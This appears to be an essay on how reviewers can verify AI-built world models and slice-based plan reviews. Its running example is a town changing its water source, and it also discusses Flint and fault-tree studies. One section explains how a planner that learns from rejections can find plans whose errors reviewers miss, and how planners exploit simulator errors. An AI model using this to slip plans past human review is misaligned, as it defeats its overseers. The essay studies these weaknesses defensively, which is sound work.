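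If the first three premises are true and reviewers have the right values for the outside causes, the model correctly predicts how the plan will affect illness. The fourth premise gives people a reason to believe the prediction. The first premise is a claim about the town, but the program takes its list of links from the model under review. The next section discusses whether this is circular.

The basic method for computing the slice is simple enough that two teams could program it independently and compare results. A more likely mistake than a programming error is to apply the method to a model that someone has updated with observations, because an observation can make previously irrelevant variables matter.

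Amtoft and Banerjee (2017), in *A Theory of Slicing for Probabilistic Control-Flow Graphs*, give an example in which a program picks two numbers, x and y, independently from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and returns x. Removing y doesn't change the probabilities for x, even if the program keeps only the cases in which y is at least 2. But if the program keeps only the cases in which x + y is at least 5, three equally likely pairs remain: (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3). The probability that x is 3 is then two thirds instead of a quarter, so a slice without y gives the wrong answer.

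In an extreme case, the only correct slice is the whole model. *Slicing Probabilistic Programs* (Hur, Nori and colleagues, 2014) describes a model with five variables, including a student's intelligence, test score and reference letter. Without observations, the test score depends only on intelligence, and the probability of a high score is 72.5%. Once the letter is observed to be good, all five variables matter and the probability rises to about 82%, but ordinary slicing would still give 72.5%.

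The town could easily make this mistake. Suppose past tests found little lead in its tap water. Either the town has few lead pipes, or the lake water was too mild to dissolve much lead from them. An ordinary slicer would leave out the lake's past chemistry because it is neither an effect of the plan nor a cause of future illness. Reviewers might then take the tests as evidence of few lead pipes, even though mild water would have produced the same results with thousands of them. The slicer should therefore include the observations behind each estimate and the other possible causes of those observations. Hur and colleagues proved that their method does this correctly, so reviewers don't have to work it out case by case.

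**Links at the plan's values.** Reviewers don't have to check a link over its whole range, because the plan and local conditions narrow down most of the values. But the plan may produce values the town has never experienced. Suppose the link from acidity to dissolved lead is based on 30 years of lake water with a pH between 7.6 and 8.2, and the river's pH is 6.8, which is more acidic. The link could fit all 30 years of data and still be wrong at 6.8, just as the haulage firm's bridge rule was wrong about convoys. Evidence from towns with acidic water would help reviewers check the link at that pH, and so would running river water through some of the town's old pipes for a few months.

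If each reviewer notices 60% of errors, as in the spreadsheet experiments, four independent reviewers would together notice about 97%. Each would need about six months to review the 123 links, which is expensive but possible for a decision about a town's water. If each link had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 12% before the review and 0.3% after it. The real chance after review would be higher because people tend to miss the same errors.

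Some links may also be too hard for anyone to judge. An engineer can test how corrosive water affects a pipe, but it is much harder to say whether the treatment plant's staff will adjust the chemicals quickly enough when the river floods. One bad link can be enough to make people ill, so it would be a mistake to approve the plan because 120 of its 123 links are fine. Reviewers need to be able to answer "we can't tell" and have that count as a reason to delay or change the plan.

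### Accepting a plan as safe or as best

Suppose the planner also considered a new well and rejected it because a wrong link predicts arsenic in the groundwater. That link isn't in the slice of the river plan, so the plan's reviewers won't see it. They could correctly approve the river water as safe, although the well would have been cheaper and healthier.

Reviewers need to check only a plan's own slice before accepting it as safe. A limit on extra illness requires comparing the plan with keeping the lake, but according to the model, the two options differ in their effect on illness only through the same 40 variables. Before accepting a plan as the best, reviewers must also check its rivals' slices, because an error in any of them could have made a better plan look worse. They can skip a rival that would lose even under the believable assumptions most favourable to it. The slices also get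 larger, because "best" usually includes cost, taste and the health of the river as well as illness, and each of these outcomes has its own causes.

People should therefore usually ask only whether a plan is safe and good enough. This fits the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which requires a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the system has satisfied it, it has no reason to keep optimising, as it would if it were maximising a score that can always go higher. However, people may miss better plans, which could be dangerous if the lake is drying up. Rejecting every plan would then leave the town without water, so reviewers would have to compare the options.

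### When the planner can try again

Even a careful review becomes unreliable if the planner can submit enough plans. If reviewers wrongly pass a share r of bad plans, the chance that at least one of n independent bad plans gets through is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For example, if they pass 1% of bad plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 gets through. To keep that chance below 1% for 100 bad plans, reviewers could pass no more than about one bad plan in 10,000.

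An approval is also weaker evidence that a plan is good when most submissions are bad. Suppose 99% of submitted plans are bad, and reviewers pass 1% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 submissions, they would pass 99 bad plans and 90 good ones, so over half of the approved plans would be bad.

The 63% figure assumes that reviewers' chances of missing each bad plan are independent. If the planner keeps submitting slight variations of one plan, reviewers who have found the mistake once will probably recognise it again, and the true chance is lower. But the chance could be much higher if the planner learns from rejections. A search that avoids whatever reviewers object to will tend to find plans whose errors they don't notice, even if nobody designed it to deceive them.

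Besides correcting the model after each rejection, the town could limit the number of submissions and require a wider review after a few rejections. None of these measures is as good as a planner that rarely submits bad plans.

### Slices of a learned simulator

Slicing works much less well on a learned simulator. In an ordinary neural network, each unit usually takes input from every unit in the layer before it, so tracing backwards from any output soon reaches almost every unit. The only slice guaranteed to include everything that affects the output may be the whole network.

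Researchers look for the parts of a model that most affect its output. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a network's slice as the units and connections whose contribution to an output exceeds a chosen threshold on a given set of inputs. A slice could help people find a fault, but it provides no guarantee for other inputs, and the many small contributions it leaves out could add up to a large one.

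Other researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that gives nearly the same output when everything else is held constant. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits for four sets of images in the usual way, by checking that circuit and network agreed on sample images. They then checked whether the two would still agree for every slight change to those images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits passed, depending on the image set.

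They also developed a method that finds circuits and proves that they agree with the full network. It places a copy of the circuit beside the full network, gives both the same input, and uses a verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any input in the chosen region. All the circuits found this way passed, and they were only slightly larger than those found without a proof. But finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second, on networks far smaller than a useful simulator of a town. The proof also covers only small changes to known inputs, and a new plan may differ from those inputs by much more.

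A network may also contain several circuits that produce the same output. In a toy example that Hadad and colleagues use, one component produces the right answer alone, and two others produce it together. Reviewers who approved one of these circuits would know nothing about the other, which might behave differently under an unusual plan.

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a network contributed to an output. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies one to image generators that work by removing noise, as the Atari simulator DIAMOND does. The result is a graph of the features that influenced part of an image. To test the graphs, the researchers removed features one at a time and measured the effects. The median correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of features by effect was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the generator. That is good enough to suggest where to look first,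 but a reviewer couldn't safely ignore a feature just because the graph ranked it low.

Methods that give each input a single overall score are even less suitable. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that they can't identify which inputs a forecast directly depends on. The town couldn't tell from a high score for rainfall whether rain matters because it dilutes the river or because it washes sewage into it.

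Builders can make slicing easier by training a network with far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a language model's parameters to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The circuits for simple tasks in Python code were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit that closes a quotation with the matching quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

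One of these circuits also revealed a fault. To work out how deeply a list was nested, the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. Slice reviewers need to be able to find faults this way, before anyone has seen the model fail.

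But each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the tasks were very simple. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero parameters remain obscure. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that 15% of these parameters in one sparse model could be interpreted individually, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

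A more practical option for now may be to keep the explicit links and use neural networks only inside them. In the town's model, a small network could predict the lead in tap water from the water's corrosiveness, the number of lead pipes and how long water stands in them. Because the network would receive no other inputs, a program could still compute the slice exactly. Reviewers would then have to test at most 41 small networks, one for each variable in the slice and one for illness, at the values the plan would produce. However, the builders must choose each network's inputs in advance, and they may leave out one that matters.

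## Whether it is circular to let the model say which parts matter

The reviewers of the town's water plan read only 123 links, because a program worked out from the model that no other links could carry the plan's effects to illness. But the model's list of links is part of what they are checking. If the list is wrong, the same mistake may keep the faulty part of the model out of what they read.

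For example, the builders may have left out the link from the water's corrosiveness to the lead in tap water. Then nothing the plan changes affects lead in the model, so the program drops lead from the slice. The reviewers approve a plan that will poison people, even though every link they read may be correct.

Most errors don't hide in this way:

| Error in the model | Effect on the slice | Can reviewers of the slice find it? |
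|---|---|---|
| The link from corrosiveness to lead is too weak | Lead stays in | Yes, by comparing the link with evidence |
| A false link, by which river silt coats the pipes and seals in the lead | Silt comes in | Yes, in the same way |
| The link from corrosiveness to lead is missing, but the plan also affects lead through water pressure | Lead stays in | Only if they ask what else affects lead |
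| The link is missing and the plan has no other route to lead | Lead drops out | No |

The charge of circularity is therefore serious for missing links and fairly weak for links that the model contains.

### Harmless and vicious circles

Philosophers call an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes the best-known modern example, from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that she has never tested. Each day she reads the gauge, believes what it shows, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many days she concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable. The gauge is reliable, but most people think she has learned nothing about its reliability.

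Requiring people to show that a source is reliable before they rely on it would be too strict. They would need a second source to test the first, a third to test the second, and so on until they ran out of sources. William Alston argued that nobody can show that sense perception is reliable without using perception somewhere. Reviewers likewise have to trust their instruments and textbooks.

A more useful test is whether the procedure would have given the same verdict if the source had been unreliable. Roxanne's procedure would have, because a gauge stuck at "full" would have produced the same perfect record. This test has problems as a general theory of knowledge, since some ordinary inductive knowledge fails it, but it is a good way to recognise a worthless check.

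Roxanne could get real evidence by measuring the fuel with a dipstick. But if she does this only when the gauge reads low, she will catch some faults and never a gauge stuck at "full". Slice review has the same weakness. Reviewers can test a link against real pipes and other towns' records, but they do this only for links the model selects.

Letting a model choose the tests can be harmless if the results come from the world and not from the model. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes a program to predict an unfamiliar game, then uses the program to plan. When the plan works, the agent earns its reward, and when a prediction fails, it uses the counterexample to repair the program. It can also experiment with actions it has rarely tried, since its plans alone might never include them. The town can't copy this method directly, because it would have to change the water and see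 who falls ill.

### The first departure from the prediction

The best reply to the charge depends on the fact that a plan unfolds in steps. Call the values of all the model's variables at one moment a state. Starting from the town's present state, the model predicts which states the plan may lead to after one week, two weeks and so on. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If events depart from the predicted course, there is a first week in which they do.
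2. At the start of that week, the town was still in a state that the model had predicted.
3. The model was therefore wrong about what follows from a predicted state.
4. Reviewers who checked what follows from every predicted state could have found the error.

The model may be badly wrong about states it doesn't predict the plan will reach. These errors do harm only if the model is also wrong about a state it does predict, because otherwise the town never reaches the unpredicted states. So letting the model determine which states people review isn't viciously circular.

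*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a clear example from a learned simulator of a robot arm, in which a grasp that missed a cube could still attach the cube to the arm. Every later prediction about where the arm would carry the cube was then wrong. But the first mistake occurred in an entirely expected state, with the gripper closing next to the cube. The researchers ran the plans, retrained the simulator on the failures, then retrained the planner. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6%, and with another simulator from 66.6% to 84.8%.

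Predictions are usually probabilities, so the argument requires a measure of error. The one-step error at a state is the largest gap between the probability the model gives to any set of next states and the true probability. For example, if the model gives a 5% chance of a flood next week and the true chance is 5.1%, the error is at least 0.001. If the one-step error is at most ε at every state the plan can reach in the model, each step stays on the predicted course with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the earlier steps did. The prediction therefore holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the bound Dalrymple and colleagues use. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.90.

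In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove a version of this bound for whole probability distributions, which shows how much the predicted and real distributions must still overlap after n steps. They assume the limit on the error applies at every state. But their proof weights each state by the smaller of its predicted and real probabilities, so states to which the model assigns zero probability contribute nothing. The model also doesn't have to be accurate for plans nobody intends to carry out. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a related result that needs accuracy only for the plan under evaluation.

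For a strict safety specification, a 90% chance of staying on course is far too low. The real probability of harm can exceed the predicted one by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 9.5% here. To keep this bound below 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps, reviewers would need a one-step error of about one in a million. They would struggle to show this for a link about how the treatment plant's staff behave. The bound is so strict because it counts every departure from the prediction as harmful, when most are probably minor.

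### How much each error contributes

The simulation lemma takes the size of the consequences into account. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the original version, which says that a model with small enough one-step errors predicts the total result of any plan nearly correctly. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an exact form. For a plan of n steps, with J as the expected harm in the world and Ĵ as the harm the model predicts, it becomes:

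J − Ĵ = Σₜ Σₛ p̂ₜ(s) × dₜ(s)

Here p̂ₜ(s) is the model's probability that the plan is in state s after t steps. The other factor, dₜ(s), is the harm due to one wrong step from that state. It equals the expected later harm if the next step follows the world, minus the expected later harm if it follows the model, with all later steps following the world in both cases.

The proof in *MOPO* (2020), a paper on planning from recorded data, replaces the world with the model one step at a time. Let Wₜ be the expected harm if the model governs the first t steps and the world governs the rest. Then W₀ is the real harm and Wₙ is the predicted harm. Wₜ and Wₜ₊₁ differ in only one step, and that step starts from a state the model has predicted. Adding up the n differences gives the formula.

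In the town's case, suppose the model gives a 10% chance that the river is in flood in any week. During a flood, the treatment plant's true chance of failing is 3%, but the model's figure is 1%. In other weeks, the model's figure is too low by 0.1 percentage points. Each failure makes 200 people ill and has no effect on later weeks.

| Type of week | Predicted share of weeks | Error in the chance of failure | Extra cases per year |
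|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 10% | 2 points | 0.1 × 0.02 × 200 × 52 = 21 |
| Other | 90% | 0.1 points | 0.9 × 0.001 × 200 × 52 = 9 |

The model would miss about 30 cases a year. Reviewers should therefore begin with floods, even though most weeks have none.

If the model gives droughts no chance, they have no row in this table, however badly the model predicts what happens in one. The first error is in the ordinary week before a real drought, when the model wrongly gave it no chance. Reviewers can find that error by checking only the states the model predicts. But to judge how much it matters, they have to know how much harm a real drought would do, and the model may contain nothing useful about that.

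*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets out a mirror form of the lemma, which weights errors by the states the plan actually visits and takes the later consequences from the model. Nobody knows how often the plan will visit each state before it starts, so this form is more useful once people can observe the plan in progress.

Long plans are much harder to vouch for because an early error can spoil every later step. The largest possible error in total harm therefore grows roughly with the square of the plan's length. If each week can bring at most one unit of harm and ε is 0.001, Lobel and Parr's bound allows an error of about 5 units over 100 weeks and about 19 over 200. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses their result to derive a planning horizon within which a planner using the model can't be badly wrong about which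 of two plans is better.

Reviewers also need to measure the model's errors in the conditions the plan would encounter. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how misleading an average over past data can be. Suppose that 0.1% of the town's records come from floods, but the plan would spend 20% of its time in similar conditions, perhaps because it draws water from a stretch of river that floods often. Those conditions would be 200 times as common under the plan as in the records, so a model with an average error of 0.1% on the records could have an average error of 20% on the plan.

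Ross and Bagnell warn that this worst case is likely in practice, because a model may greatly underestimate costs where data are scarce, and the planner then favors plans that lead there. They propose collecting half of each new batch of data by running the latest plan and half by exploring more widely, then refitting the model and planning again. On a simulated helicopter, this produced better flying than fitting the model to data gathered without running the plans. Another method, which stopped exploring after the first round, soon stopped improving.

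### What the argument requires

The first-departure argument is valid, but it promises reviewers less than it seems to. It has four requirements:

- The description of the state must be complete. If something outside the description also affects what happens next, two towns in the same described state can have different futures, and checking the state once won't settle what follows from it.
- Reviewers must check that nothing else changes, as well as checking the links they can see.
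- The review must cover every predicted state, including improbable ones that could do great harm.
- The evidence must come from outside the model.

Slice review falls short on the requirement to check that nothing else changes. When river water first enters the old pipes, the town is in a state that the model predicted, as the argument implies. Someone who asks what will happen next to everything in the town may well think of lead, but someone who checks only the links in the slice won't, because no link connects the water to lead. The argument therefore justifies letting the model choose the states, but not which changes to look for in them.

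Reviewers have to check general rules, such as how much lead dissolves at each acidity, because there are too many predicted states to check individually. Even if each of the 40 variables in the slice had only two possible values, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations. Reviewers also have to make sure that each rule covers all the combinations the plan could produce.

Kearns and Singh dealt with incomplete coverage by modelling only "known" states, in which their learning program had tried every action many times. They merged all other states into a single one that earned no reward and had no exit. A review could similarly count every unchecked state as a violation of the safety specification, so that no plan could pass by entering one. This precaution is sensible but works only if the checked region is large enough to contain useful plans. In their proof, the number of trials needed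 to make a state "known" also grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

A model's predictions can reveal very little about its own mistakes. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, November 2026) tested planners that search inside learned simulators. In one task, an agent had to move through a door between two rooms. The plan's predicted cost kept falling over 30 rounds of search, but the share of plans that actually worked peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30.

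The researchers then tried to separate the failing plans from the good ones using only the simulator's predictions. The best score was 0.56 on this task and 0.63 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted endings of the failing plans looked as realistic as real data. Using the simulator to check whether its own plan looked normal was barely more useful than Roxanne's record of her gauge.

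### Absent links are claims too

In an explicit model, the absence of a link from one variable to another is a claim that changing the first, with everything else fixed, has no direct effect on the second. The town's model has 1,000 variables, which form 999,000 ordered pairs. It has links for 3,000 of these pairs and none for the other 996,000. Reviewers who read only the links have therefore read about 0.3% of the model's claims about direct effects.

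Most of the absent links can't matter to this plan. To open a new route from the plan to illness, a single missing link must start at something the plan affects and end at something that causes illness. The plan affects 200 variables and illness has 300 causes, so at most 60,000 pairs qualify, or 6% of the total. The link from corrosiveness to lead is one of them. Missing links that start at the plan itself or end at illness itself add about 500.

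Reviewers could look through the 60,000 pairs in about half a working year if they spent a minute on each. A minute would be long enough to dismiss the idea that boat traffic affects the number of lead pipes, but not to investigate anything difficult. At eight hours per pair, the review would take 240 working years.

A missing link can also matter without opening a new route. If the builders forgot that the number of lead pipes affects the lead in tap water, the plan's route through lead would still be in the slice, but the model's estimate of the harm from that route would be wrong. Such a link runs from one of the 800 variables the plan doesn't affect to one of the 40 in the slice or to illness, which adds 32,800 pairs.

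The check of 60,000 pairs can miss a path from the plan to illness if the model lacks two of the path's links. Suppose river water tastes worse, so some households start drinking from their garden wells, which contain bacteria that cause gut infections. The model includes garden wells only because they lower the water table, and it has no link from taste to well use or from well use to gut infections. In the model, well use doesn't cause illness, so the link from taste to well use isn't among the 60,000 pairs. The plan doesn't affect well use in the model either, so the link from well use to gut infections isn't among them.

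There are 200 × 540 × 300, or 32.4 million, possible routes of this kind through the 540 variables that seem unrelated to the plan or illness. Reviewers don't have to examine them one by one, because every missing route must at some point leave the set of variables already included in the model as effects of the plan, or take a missing link within that set. So reviewers can ask what else the plan and each of its 200 effects would change, then ask the same about any new effect they find. If all the answers are right, no missing route of any length remains among the variables in the model.

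This takes 201 open questions instead of 60,000 closed ones. At eight hours per question, one person could finish in about ten months. The method also scales better than checking pairs. A model with ten million links and three links per variable has about 3.3 million variables. If a plan affected 1% of them, answering the questions would take one person about 130 working years, or a thousand reviewers about seven weeks.

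The weakness is that people may find the questions hard. A water engineer who knows what puts lead into water may not know what households do when their water tastes bad. It would help to have one group list everything that each effect could change and another list everything that could cause each illness.

### Drawing the map twice

The answers are much more useful if people give them before seeing the model. Someone who has just read a diagram of 40 variables will tend to think about those 40. The town could give the plan to a separate team of engineers, doctors and residents, and ask them to draw their own map of what affects what. They would not need to estimate how strong each effect is. A program could then list every link on their map that is missing from the model, and reviewers would have to explain or fix each difference.

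Comparing two independent maps also gives a rough estimate of how many routes both have missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 50 routes from the plan to illness, another finds 40, and 32 are on both lists. The second team found 64% of the first team's routes. If it also found 64% of all routes, there are about 62 in total. The two lists contain 58 different routes, so about four are missing from both.

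This estimate assumes that the teams overlook things independently. It is probably too low, because people tend to miss the same errors. If each map misses 10% of links independently, 1% of links are missing from both. If half of each map's misses come from gaps in literature that both teams used, just over 5% of links are missing from both.

AI systems could draw many such maps with little effort, and people could check where they differ. As with AI critics, the maps should come from different model families, and at least one should come from people who know the place.

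### A second model from other data

A second working model, built by other people from other data, can do more than a map because it also predicts how large the effects are. The program can compute a slice from each model, and reviewers can read everything that appears in either slice. If the second model was built from data on towns with acidic water, it is much more likely to contain the link to lead, since those towns have had the problem.

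A check can help even when it is trained on the same data as the simulator. Tian and colleagues trained a small separate network on the recordings that the simulator had learned from. The network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which movements would lead from one to the other. If the planned movements differ from this estimate, the planner lowers the plan's score. After 30 rounds of search, success on the two-room task rose from 39% to 76%, with no change to the simulator.

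Some of the simulator's errors on this task came from position labels that disagreed with the images. The check worked without anyone correcting those labels, but retraining the simulator on corrected ones raised success slightly further, to 82%. A second look at the data therefore didn't fully replace better data, and it couldn't have revealed a danger that appears in none of the recordings.

### Disturbing the parts that seem irrelevant

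Changing something outside the slice, such as crop prices, is a poor way to test an explicit model for a missing link. The program left crop prices out because the model contains no route through them, so the predicted effect of the plan on illness will stay the same whether or not the world has such a route.

Adding links that the model lacks is more useful. A program could insert each of the 60,000 possible links in turn, at the greatest strength that anyone finds believable, and recalculate the plan's effect on illness. If the plan still meets the specification, nobody needs to investigate that link on its own. If 2% of the links would make the plan unacceptable, investigating those 1,200 at eight hours each would take about five working years. This test is a good way to decide where to look, but it adds only one link at a time, so it would miss the pair of links through the garden wells.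 It also relies on the model's other links. If the model's estimate of how much illness lead causes is too low, the test may wrongly rule out the link to lead, so reviewers should first check the links that lead directly into illness.

The town can also disturb the real system. When it tries out river water in old pipes, it could use an empty block of houses and measure both what the model predicts will change and what it predicts will stay the same. A rise in lead would expose the missing link even if nobody had thought of it. Measuring only the 40 variables in the slice would repeat the model's mistake. Because the houses are empty, though, the trial couldn't show whether residents would dislike the taste and go back to their garden wells.

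## What the model leaves out

A review can look for missing links between variables in the model, but a variable may itself be missing. An omission is anything absent from the model that matters to the decision, such as a variable, a link, a person or a possible result. Every model leaves out almost everything, and most of the gaps are harmless. Reviewers have to find the few that matter without a list of what is missing.

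### Kinds of omission

| What is missing | Example from the town's water plan | Who might know about it |
|---|---|---|
| A variable | The number of lead pipes | Plumbers |
| An actor | A factory upstream that sometimes spills solvent | The environment agency |
| An action | When bacteria turn up, staff add chlorine, which can form harmful by-products in river water | The treatment plant's staff |
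| A mechanism | Corrosive water dissolves lead, although the model contains both the water's acidity and the pipes | A water chemist |
| An outcome | Lead slows children's development, but the specification counts only diagnosed illness | Paediatricians |
| A stretch of time | The model covers one year, and the coating inside the pipes takes two to wear away | Engineers in a town that has already switched |

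In an explicit model, a missing mechanism is a missing link, which reviewers can find by asking what else each effect would change. A missing outcome may be a fault in the safety specification as well as in the model. If so, improving the model alone would still let a harmful plan through. A missing stretch of time is easy to overlook because, if a model covers only one year, everything it predicts for that year can be true.

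Reviewers of machine-written world models have particular reason to look for omissions. When five language models wrote world models of open-ended situations, omissions were the main structural error for four of the five language models.

### Leaving something out on purpose

*Physical AI* (2026) treats a world model as a compact description that has to preserve only the answers people need from it. A robot's model of a drawer can leave out the wood's texture, but it must allow for a latch if the robot is to predict whether the drawer will open.

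The builders of the town's model may have left out corrosion for a good reason, since lake water had dissolved hardly any lead in 30 years, or they may never have thought of it. The finished model looks the same either way, because it has no variable for corrosion.

Builders can keep a list of what they deliberately left out of the model, with the reason for each exclusion and the condition that reason depends on. An entry might read "corrosion left out; valid while the town drinks lake water." A program can check whether a plan changes a listed condition, so it would catch a plan to switch the town to river water. Keeping the list takes little work and helps prevent a simplification that suited one plan from being reused in another where it doesn't hold, but the list can't include omissions the builders never thought of.

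### A correct review that passes a harmful plan

Suppose the town's specification allows up to 20 extra cases of illness a year, and the model has no variables for corrosion, lead or pipes. The model predicts that river water will cause 12 extra stomach infections. Reviewers check every link in the slice. The links are all correct, and the river water does cause 12 extra infections.

The model leaves out the lead pipes in 5,000 houses, where 1,000 young children live. River water raises the share of these children with lead poisoning from 2% to 7%, which adds 50 cases to the model's estimate of 12. The true total is 62, three times the limit. Checking the links already in the model more carefully would not have changed its estimate.

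The argument that reviewers can find an error at the first departure from the prediction assumes a complete description of the state, which this model lacks. A second town could have plastic pipes and the same values for all the model's variables. If both towns switched to river water, only the first town's children would be poisoned. The model describes the two towns identically, so nobody can tell from its description which outcome will follow.

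The omission also delays evidence that the model is wrong. Lead levels start to rise in the first week, but no prediction has failed yet because the model predicts nothing about lead. The first prediction to fail is the number of illnesses, perhaps months later, when doctors test the children's blood. Lead poisoning often has no obvious symptoms, so if nobody tests the children, that prediction may appear to have come true.

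### The Flint water switch

Flint, Michigan, made a similar switch in April 2014, under a state-appointed emergency manager. To save money, the city stopped buying treated Lake Huron water from Detroit and began treating Flint River water. Detroit's water had contained orthophosphate, a chemical that helps form a protective coating inside pipes. Flint's plant added no corrosion inhibitor, and the river water was more corrosive, partly because it contained much more chloride. The coating broke down and lead dissolved into the water.

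The state's environment department had told the plant that it could complete two six-month rounds of tests before deciding whether to control corrosion. A task force appointed by Michigan's governor concluded in March 2016 that the department had misinterpreted the federal rule on lead. The tests were also unreliable because residents were instructed to run their taps beforehand, which can flush out lead and lower the readings.

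Residents soon complained about the water's colour, smell and taste. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using it at an engine plant because it was corroding parts. Flint did not return to Detroit's water until October 2015. A study led by the paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha found that the share of young children with raised blood lead had risen from 2.4% to 4.9%.

Flint's officials weren't relying on a formal world model, but their decision left out lead corrosion, just as the town's did. Water engineers had understood lead corrosion for decades, and the federal rule on it dated from 1991. One more expert with the power to delay the switch might have been enough to correct the omission.

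Consulting more experts is much less helpful against a danger that nobody has discovered. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears* that the pesticide DDT came into widespread use before scientists had considered its side effects. Reviewers can reasonably hope to catch most omissions like Flint's, but they should expect to miss some undiscovered dangers.

### What people believe about the water

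A model of lead contamination in tap water can describe the pipes correctly and still leave out what residents believe. If residents think bacteria are the danger, they may boil the water, which kills bacteria but does not remove lead. If they distrust the tap, they may drink from garden wells. Beliefs are easy to omit because no sensor measures them, and good forecasts of other things don't show that a model handles beliefs well.

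*CivWorldBench* (2026) tested language models as world models of artificial societies with many agents. It scored them separately on forecasting quantities, inferring agents' traits and beliefs, and predicting what an intervention would do. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but scored below chance at inferring traits. Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than a forecast of no effect.

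The models also often got intermediate steps wrong even when their final answers were right. In a separate test, the performance of agents using a world model was more closely related to the model's skill with beliefs and interventions than to its forecasting. The societies were simulated, so the scores may not carry over to a real town. Still, they suggest that reviewers should check directly how a model represents what people believe, instead of inferring it from a good record of forecasting prices or traffic.

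### How people judge an incomplete list

The best-known evidence that people overlook what is missing comes from fault trees, diagrams that group everything that might go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, plus one for all other problems. College students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start and estimated how many were due to each branch.

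Other groups saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. Everyone read that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. If people had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved all of those branches' share to "other". Slovic and colleagues report what happened, including in a repeat of the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average:

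| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | Their estimate for "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

(The third column comes from the estimates of 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, which put "other" at 7.8% and 6.0%.)

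The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" with the first shortened tree and 28% with the second. The mechanics moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter by Richards Heuer for intelligence analysts, says the effect was much greater for non-mechanics. The figures fit Heuer's description slightly better, though the groups of mechanics were small. Either way, experienced professionals made less than half of the necessary adjustment for things as familiar as the ignition.

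In a second study, students who saw a shortened tree also judged a car less likely overall to fail to start. This is more worrying for a review, because an incomplete model may lead a reviewer to think the plan is safer, as well as to blame the wrong causes.

The result has held up, but people disagree about the reason. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) again describe a shortfall in the "other" branch and test three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). It may be unclear which branch a cause belongs to, so people may count a loose wire under a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

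Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Reviewers who can't think of missing causes need to make their own list first. Unclear branches need better definitions. If reviewers trust the model too much, it may help to secretly remove a few important parts and see whether they notice, which would also measure how well they find gaps.

Splitting up the "other" category may also help. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. The town's reviewers could give separate estimates for unlisted microbes, unlisted chemicals and unlisted changes in what people drink.

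Experience helps reviewers mainly to notice omissions that resemble earlier ones. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, suggests that when experts judge a fault tree complete, they are probably comparing it with similar trees and with the omissions people typically make. If nobody has tried a kind of plan before, reviewers have no typical omissions to compare it with. A more systematic check doesn't solve the problem, because an omission can undermine the assumptions the check starts from.

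### What nuclear engineers left out

Nuclear engineers have long struggled with whether their risk models are complete. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees to estimate that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Three years later a review group, the Lewis Committee, praised the study's advances but was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, though the committee could not say by how much. The committee also accepted that no fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, and said analysts should instead aim to show that whatever they have left out adds little to the risk.

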